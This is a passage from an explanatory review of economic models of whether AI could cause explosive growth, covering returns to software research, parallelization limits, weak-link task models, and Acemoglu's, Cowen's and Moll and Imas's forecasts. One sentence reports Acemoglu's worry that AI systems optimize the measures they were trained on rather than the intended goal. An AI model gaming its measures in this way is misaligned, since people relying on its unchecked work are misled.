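In principle, r is easy to measure by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli collects the published estimates. Those for language models and one of the two for computer vision come from Ho and Whitfill, and the other comes from Davidson and Houlden. The chess estimate comes from research presented in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Tadepalli's own estimate is for the computing power needed to run AI models.

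| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.5 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.8 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.9 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that values between 1.2 and 1.9 would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if AI did all AI research and nothing else held progress back.

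Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency and capability both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect only the spread of published estimates. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

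Estimates of r depend partly on what counts as a research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review the data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By one estimate, algorithms each year need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given capability. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 1.2. But researchers also needed computing power for experiments, and the companies' supply of it grew about 3.3-fold a year. If salaries make up a third of research costs and computing power the rest, r falls to about 1.0. Other estimates of efficiency progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put r anywhere between 0.8 and 2.1.

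A larger problem for a software-only explosion is that computing power for experiments would stop growing. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, AI labour can expand only the other third, and r would have to exceed 3 for an explosion to occur, which is higher than any central estimate in the table. How far extra researchers can make up for missing computing power is disputed. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they also point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and might learn to do so better.

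This objection has less force against the full model of Davidson and colleagues, where growing output pays for more chips. Most of the uncertainty about software also has little effect on the 13 percent threshold. The threshold stays between about 14 and 10 percent for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, provided that hardware's β really is 0.2.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin and Trammell, test the feedback with data on current AI systems. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent a point since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. They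 conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger. Both figures are rough, because the model behind the 15 percent has uncertain inputs and engineers' reports of their own speed are weak evidence.

AI can also help by choosing better experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI systems with human experts, found that the computing power saved by good choices doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, or rose about 16 percent a point. If AI directed all of a laboratory's experiments, and experiments made up two thirds of its research spending, better taste alone would supply about 10 of the 15 percent. In a separate model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the same estimate raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone produces a singularity from 51 to 88 percent.

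Acceleration in AI research might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce economic output. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI may learn to improve algorithms sooner than it learns work whose results are hard to judge. In the condition of Davidson and colleagues, fS would then be high and every other f low. Software could then improve very quickly while output grew little faster than before.

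Even narrow progress can stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion until the other process took up nearly all the computing power.

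### Limits on parallel research

Models of automated research usually allow for some duplication, so that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. But in these models, progress can still become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and several of these steps must happen in sequence.

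Two things limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. First, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Second, researchers must coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

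Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever raises the amount of research that people or machines can usefully do at the same time. Tools for coordinating teams of AI agents are one example. A simplified version of the software equation shows what this changes. Suppose the supply of AI researchers grows in proportion to S, but the number that can work usefully at once grows only as S^p. The equation becomes

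dS/dt = S^(1 + p − β).

If β is 0.8 and p is 1 or more, parallelization keeps up with the supply of researchers and growth explodes as before. If p is 0.9, growth still explodes but takes twice as long to reach infinity from the same starting growth rate. If p is 0.8, growth is exponential, which may still be much faster than before automation. If β is 1, as Davidson and colleagues assume for software, any p below 1 makes software progress slow down unless other sectors contribute to the feedback.

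Nobody has measured p. To estimate it, Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for a fixed period and recording the group size at which additional agents stop helping. Trammell still thinks that automating R&D will probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so automation could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But copies share biases, and a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group.

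### Explosive growth without a singularity

In equations where the growth of S depends on a power of S, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, with S becoming infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If S increases by S · log(S) per unit of time, for example, its growth rate rises without limit, but S remains finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I explosion.

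Ord's main objection is that differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous, whereas an AI system has to finish improving its successor before the successor can begin its own work. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the improvements. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.

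Growth can be very fast without this. Suppose the system's ability starts at 2, and each round takes six months and squares it. Ability reaches 4 after six months, 16 after a year, 256 after 18 months and 65,536 after two years.

Some rounds are short because an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds. But long training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and Ord notes that a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades to design. AI may shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over research from people, then settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time stopped falling, and finally level off.

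These arguments are a reason not to take the six-year date literally, since the simulation reaches infinity only if the feedback keeps speeding up. They are a much weaker objection to explosive growth that settles at a high but steady rate.

Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at every future level of technology. An r above 1 today is evidence that progress can accelerate for now. However, Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without an assumption about the form of the equation. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times and how quickly these are falling.

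## The view that acceleration will be slow because some tasks stay human

Several growth theorists whose equations allow explosive growth expect it to take decades. They accept that AI may eventually do nearly all work, and that automating research would speed up automation itself. But as long as some essential tasks need people, those tasks are weak links that limit total output. Charles Jones of Stanford has done the most to develop this argument, working with Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

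### Spending shifts to what machines do badly

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. For example, as food became plentiful, spending moved to services that had barely become more efficient. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the limit on growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

In their model, machines do a share m of all tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are complements. With σ at 0.5, the division of income is

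capital share / labour share = (m/(1 − m))² / (K/L).

Automation raises capital's share of income, while additional machines lower it by making the output of automated tasks cheap. Suppose machines do half the tasks, the economy has two units of capital per worker, and capital earns a third of income. If capital per worker quadruples without further automation, output rises by only a third and capital's share falls to 11 percent. If the share of tasks done by machines also rises to two thirds, output grows to 2.25 times its original level and capital still earns a third of income.

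The two forces can offset each other for centuries. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year, until people do almost none of them. Growth still settles near 2 percent a year and workers still earn about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them have become more expensive than the automated ones. This would explain how 150 years of automation could leave the growth rate unchanged. But if automation is too fast relative to saving, the capital share climbs to 100 percent and growth follows the AK pattern. If machines also keep improving at the tasks they already do, growth tends to speed up.

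### When the same equations explode

Aghion and colleagues also describe routes to a singularity. In one, machines do all the research while people still make the goods, and output can become infinite at a finite date, but only if β is below 1. The best-known estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1, which rules out that route on its own.

Another route doesn't require machines to do everything. If tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, growth explodes when

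f/((1 − m)β) > 1,

where f is the share of research tasks that machines do and m is their share of production. The left side is the same as the term for other research in the condition of Davidson and colleagues. With β at 3.1, machines that did all research would also have to do 68 percent of production. If they did half of research, the figure would be 84 percent. Measured by capital's share of income, machines do about 40 percent today.

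Aghion and colleagues doubt that tasks substitute for each other this easily. They consider a σ below 1 the natural assumption for research, since with a σ above 1, accumulating capital would produce explosive growth even without automation. With σ below 1, both routes require machines to do every task. If some steps of research still need people, AI might even slow growth, because it could help rivals quickly take an inventor's customers with a slightly better product, which makes inventing less profitable.

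### How much free machines can add

A short derivation shows how tightly a few human tasks can limit output. Divide all tasks into two groups, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂. With σ at 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula adds up reciprocals:

1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂,

where a and b are the weights of the two groups. Under competition, each group's share of income equals its term's share of the sum. Now suppose machines supply the first group in unlimited amounts, so that its term falls to zero. If that group earned a share s of income, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former value, and output rises by a factor of

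1/(1 − s).

For any other σ below 1, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, infinite software would therefore make the country about 2 percent richer. If labour's share of income were 0.6 and everything that capital does today became free, output would rise by at most two thirds.

| Tasks that become free | Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
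|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| All but a last few tasks | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for AI that does all cognitive work, and they assume that such work is half of what workers are paid for. A 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. In the published version of his essay, Charles Jones puts cognitive work at half of all inputs. Conversable Economist reports that the gain in that version is 19 percent, which matches the third row with σ at 0.2.

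The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, but displaced workers can move into those tasks. Suppose AI takes over half of all labour, and the people who did it become as productive in the remaining human jobs as those already there. If σ is 0.5, output then doubles instead of rising by 50 percent. If σ is 0.3, it rises by 48 percent instead of 19. This also explains why Erdil and Besiroglu found that automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 100-fold, while the formula gives a tenfold rise.

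Computing is the best historical example of a task that became almost free. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of US business income rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, as expected if σ is below 1. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half century of 2 percent growth. But computers were good at a limited range of tasks, and it is unclear how fast AI will widen that range.

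### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past growth came from that widening. The latest full draft of their paper, from March 2026, covers the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software publishing. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, based on published estimates for capital and labour.

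Official statistics record output, hours and income shares, but not which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list about 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each period. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

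The calculation also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that remain. They appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy to automate, while walking and seeing are not. Firms would then automate first where labour is least productive and most expensive. Researchers could test this, but so far it is an assumption.

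Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes each hour of labour more valuable. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent raises labour's contribution by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 percent, so people's improvement at their tasks and all other sources of TFP growth together contributed roughly nothing. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950. TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year, and because capital earned only about 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

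Replacing a worker with a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that at least 87 percent of the TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of reaching 42 percent. In the four industries, stopping the automation of new tasks in 1987 would have eliminated from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

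The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's count. If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the loss that the method can establish would be close to zero. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity fell. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even with no new tasks to use them on.

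### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which yields more ideas. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, at a rate governed by a parameter, β, set to 3.

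The first simulation projects forward from the history of private business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do all tasks or leave 3 percent to people forever. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but with permanent human tasks it falls back towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

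In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call this explosion "notably slow", but before income becomes infinite, growth must pass both Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent a year and Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 30 percent.

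They also consider an intermediate case, in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Whether growth explodes then depends on the strength of the feedback, which is approximately

(human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth.

Growth explodes if the feedback exceeds 1. For private business it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, and for the computer industry it is about 2. If ChatGPT had estimated the automation rate in private business at 2 percent instead of 1.7, the result would have been 1.1. So the conclusion that past trends stop short of an explosion is fragile, but the conclusion that any explosion would be slow to arrive is much sturdier. With the feedback at 1.1 and growth starting from 2 percent, a rough formula in the paper gives infinite income in about 400 years. With the feedback just below 1, growth in the intermediate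 case still approaches 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time.

The numbers have changed considerably between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used a σ of 0.5, and growth exploded even in the intermediate case. Balsinde (2026), in a piece also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which full automation led to infinite income after about two centuries. The March draft lowered σ to 0.3 and introduced the simulation based on computers. Jones's May slides call that simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere" and give faster growth for it.

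| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% | not given |
| Income in 2060 compared with constant growth, past trends | 19% higher | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Growth in 2040, if all machines improve like computers | not simulated | 9.6% | 13% |

By July σ was down to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the paper. Through all these revisions, the simulation based on past trends has kept its main result, that income in 2060 is less than a fifth higher than it would be under constant growth.

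### Bottlenecks in research

The most obvious way for AI to end slow growth is to speed up research, but research has weak links too. Charles Jones points out in his 2026 essay that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies how much AI could speed up progress in particular fields, from cancer drugs to software design. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold progress back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, connects this last factor to Baumol, because steps that are hard to improve become the bottleneck.

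Suppose AI does half of a field's research, measured by cost, and σ is 0.5. Under the ceiling formula, doubling AI's productivity at its tasks raises total research effort by a third. A tenfold improvement raises it by 82 percent, and an infinite one by 100 percent, so most of the benefit of a far more intelligent system comes from the first tenfold improvement. Widening the range of tasks AI does has a much larger effect. If AI did 90 percent of the research, a tenfold improvement would raise total effort to more than five times its original level.

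A system that outperforms every scientist at some tasks might therefore do little for growth. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones still suggests that AI may matter most in research, because that is the only place it would change the growth rate itself.

These bottlenecks need not be permanent. Davidson et al. and Tadepalli show that research can keep accelerating if automation spreads fast enough to the remaining human tasks.

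### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but reject the idea that AI will remove those links at anything like the historical pace. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, Dominic Coey (2026) observes that a growth economist could have written down the model's basic ingredients ten years earlier. The model relies on decades of data, but the reason to expect something new comes from the last three to five years.

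The model assumes that research will keep turning effort into ideas as it did before. But AI may make it easier to combine earlier findings and choose promising experiments. Coey acknowledges that the evidence for this is still largely anecdotal.

Another objection is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas inventors can choose what to automate. The tasks that hold back growth become expensive, which gives inventors a strong incentive to automate them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia describe one way this could happen, in which people who keep doing a scarce task generate data for the machines that will replace them. However, the same incentive existed throughout the twentieth century, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The objection works only if AI makes inventors much better at responding to that incentive.

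Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't separately represent AI that improves AI. The model of Davidson and colleagues separates software from other technology and produces much faster growth, but its main results assume that tasks are easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti believe.

Another suggestion is that machines could help people with the remaining tasks, instead of only replacing them. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI tools raised that rate to 3 percent, an economy with permanent human tasks would eventually grow by about 3 percent a year, which is much faster than 0.5 percent but not explosive.

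The March draft appeared 18 days after Coey's essay. It doesn't mention the essay, but its simulation based on computers partly addresses the complaint about extrapolating from ordinary automation. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix. Bayesian Investor thinks even the faster simulation is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

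That disagreement is mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Once no essential task needs a person, the value of σ between human and automated tasks no longer matters, and growth is limited by things like energy instead. That conclusion follows from the model, but the 2030 date is a forecast that depends on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones, and on engineers solving the remaining hardware problems within a few years.

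Charles Jones replies to such forecasts that adoption has usually taken longer than people expected. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. The blog Conversable Economist adds that organisations and politics can also be weak links, and may change slowly even where the technology is ready.

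Jones still expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that the harms could come sooner than the gains. Large gains require machines to take over nearly every link in the chain, but someone can do great damage by using AI to break a single link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

Historical data can't yet settle how fast AI will automate the tasks that people still do. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do long software tasks. Extending the count of automated tasks to 2026 would directly test whether machines are now taking over work faster than 1.7 percent a year.

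## The view that growth will stay in single digits for the next ten to fifteen years

Jones and Tonetti's simulations run to 2060 and beyond. Other economists look only ten to fifteen years ahead and expect growth to stay in single digits throughout. They reach this view in two very different ways. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, adds up what AI is likely to save on work that people already do and gets a tiny total. Benjamin Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They think this might double economic growth, but they see several reasons why it won't reach 10 percent.

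### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the task's share of GDP times the percentage saved. If tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP become 10 percent cheaper, for example, TFP rises by 0.5 percent. A forecast therefore needs only the share of GDP that AI will affect and the average saving.

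For the share, Acemoglu starts from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the AI model GPT-4 rate about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each AI could do. He counts only tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities. Weighted by wages, these make up 20 percent of the economy. Many of them would cost more to automate than firms would save. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision and found that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

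The saving comes from two experiments. In one, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved problems 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent, but this applies only to labour, which accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the affected work. The overall saving is therefore 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent, and

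TFP gain over ten years = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

| Version of the calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.66% |
| Adding an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster | 0.89% |
| Firms profitably automate 30 percent of exposed tasks | about 0.9% |
| Smaller savings in tasks that are hard for AI to learn | 0.53% |

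Acemoglu prefers the last figure because it allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because anyone can see whether it worked. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the right answer depends on the patient's history and often nobody confirms it. Without that confirmation, AI has to learn by imitating doctors and will tend to perform like an average one. Acemoglu classifies 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and guesses that AI will save 7 percent of labour costs on it, half the saving in customer service.

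Firms also invest more when productivity rises, so GDP grows by more than TFP. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or at most about 1.6 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation.

The weakest input is probably the 23 percent figure. It is an estimate for computer vision, and Acemoglu applies it to every kind of AI because he has no better source. The experiments are also dated. They tested systems from the first years of generative AI as assistants to people, and the writing tasks took 20 to 30 minutes. AI agents can now do much longer tasks, at least in software.

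### Why the formula can't produce an explosion

Better inputs would raise the estimate, but not to explosive growth. Even if AI saved 40 percent of labour costs in every task in the economy, output would be about 40 percent larger once investment had caught up, which adds 3.4 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. However, Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, because it measures the direct effect of cheaper tasks and treats any further effects as negligible.

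Acemoglu's model lacks the main feedback loops because its economy is static. Nobody in it does research or reinvests this year's output in more machines for next year. He also leaves out AI's effect on science, because he considers large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. This is a substantive judgement about the next ten years, and the one Davidson and colleagues would dispute most.

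In Acemoglu's model, machines are made from output. If they could do enough tasks cheaply enough, output would produce machines that produce more output, and total output would be infinite. This is a static form of the AK argument. Acemoglu imposes a condition that rules out infinite output, so his 0.66 percent figure is not evidence against that argument.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new tasks. He accepts that these could add more to productivity than savings on existing work, but warns that some would do harm. In a rough calculation based on social media and computer security, harmful new activities add 2 percent to measured GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels.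 The criticism is fair if the 0.66 percent is taken as a forecast of everything AI will do, but the number is easier to defend as an estimate of what the assistants of 2023 could save on existing office work.

### A tenfold larger estimate from the same formula

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows their inputs alongside Acemoglu's.

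| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The tenfold difference comes from several smaller ones, because each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is higher and the formula multiplies them. A forecaster who is moderately more optimistic about every input gets a much higher number, so the method is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

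Aghion and Bunel also estimate that if AI raises productivity growth as much as past technological revolutions did, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Under either of their approaches, growth in the United States would rise to roughly 3 percent.

The calculator also includes the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In the extreme one, AI more than doubles productivity in the work it affects, and TFP rises by 13.4 percent in six years, an average of 2.1 percentage points a year. That average covers only TFP, so it isn't comparable with the 15 percent output growth the scenario reaches by 2030.

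### What Acemoglu says about newer systems

Acemoglu discussed his estimate on Conversations with Tyler in July 2026 (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*). He said that AI models had advanced faster than he expected, but that the applications ordinary firms need had developed slowly. He would revise his numbers "up a little bit, but not radically". AI agents could change his mind if, within two or three years, they produced many applications that small and medium-sized firms could buy off the shelf. He expects one or two years of very rapid growth in the decade to 2034, but modest average growth over the decade.

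He also doubts that the newest systems are as capable as they look. In posts collected by the economist Joshua Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he calls their abilities impressive but suggests that laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", meaning systems that optimize the measures they were trained on and become more likely to fail as people demand more of them. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. The effect on growth depends on whether firms can trust such systems with work that nobody checks.

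### Moll and Imas's argument

Moll and Imas share none of these doubts about the technology. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in its abilities has already begun. They disagree with people at AI companies who expect the economy to keep pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses growth of 30 percent or more in his essay *Situational Awareness*. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

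Moll and Imas suggest that forecasters of explosive growth extrapolate from their own surroundings, where work has changed quickly, to an economy that mostly looks different. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent adds 2 to 3 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 in Acemoglu's GDP estimates. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Moll has bet money that growth will stay below 15 percent through 2033.

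They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold. This makes their position strong even if each assumption is fairly plausible. If the assumptions were independent and each had a 55 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 5 percent. But the assumptions aren't independent, like the obstacles on Erdil and Besiroglu's list. AI good enough to automate research would probably also make automation spread faster.

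### Fast automation of the whole economy

Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and economists call this pattern of delayed gains a J-curve. Acemoglu cites an estimate that for digital technologies the flat part of the curve lasts at least 20 years. He also reports that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. In an October 2026 commentary, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer still finds no AI boom in the productivity data and expects none until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it.

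Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks some sectors will take decades to adopt AI. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) builds on Baumol's observation that spending shifts to sectors where productivity grows slowly, and adds that government runs or subsidises many of them. A software firm that ignores AI may soon lose its customers, but a public school or a hospital probably won't. In an interview with Sana Labs, Cowen guesses that perhaps half of the economy is this slow to change. New firms will often have to displace the old ones, which can take a generation, or about 30 years by his estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

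Cowen puts AI's effect on growth at about half a percentage point a year. He bases this on the United States between 1995 and 1998, when productivity growth rose by about that much as firms adopted basic software and better inventory management. He treats the figure as closer to a minimum than a best guess, and in the July 2026 conversation he told Acemoglu that he would be shocked if today's AI did not do at least as much. Acemoglu answered that half a point would be "an amazing thing", and that the 1990s boom had followed 20 years of investment. An extra half a point a year for 30 years would make the economy 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

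Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, objected that the usual explanation of slow sectors depends on a shortage of workers. In that explanation, a barber's wage rises because barbers could take better-paid jobs elsewhere. If AI can supply every barbershop and restaurant with a thousand times as many workers, the shortage disappears. Cowen replied that the problem is more general, because inputs other than labour would then limit output. Patel's objection weakens the wage explanation, but even an unlimited supply of AI doctors would still need licences to practise and hospitals willing to use them.

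A better answer to Cowen is that growth can be very fast even if a large part of the economy is never automated. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes a model by Tom Davidson, in which larger AI training runs automate more tasks, and caps the share of tasks that AI can ever do.

| Ceiling on automated tasks | Peak growth of world output | Years of double-digit growth |
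|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 on |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

If half of all tasks stay human, as Cowen's guess would suggest, growth in the model still peaks between 12 and 23 percent. However, the model assumes that AI reaches this limit quickly, so the result counters the objection that automation will be incomplete but not Cowen's main point, that it will be slow. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, unlimited machine output in half of all tasks makes the economy four times as large. Spread over ten years, that adds about 15 percentage points to annual growth, enough to count as explosive, but over Cowen's 30 years the same automation adds only 4.7.

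### Continued spending on what machines produce

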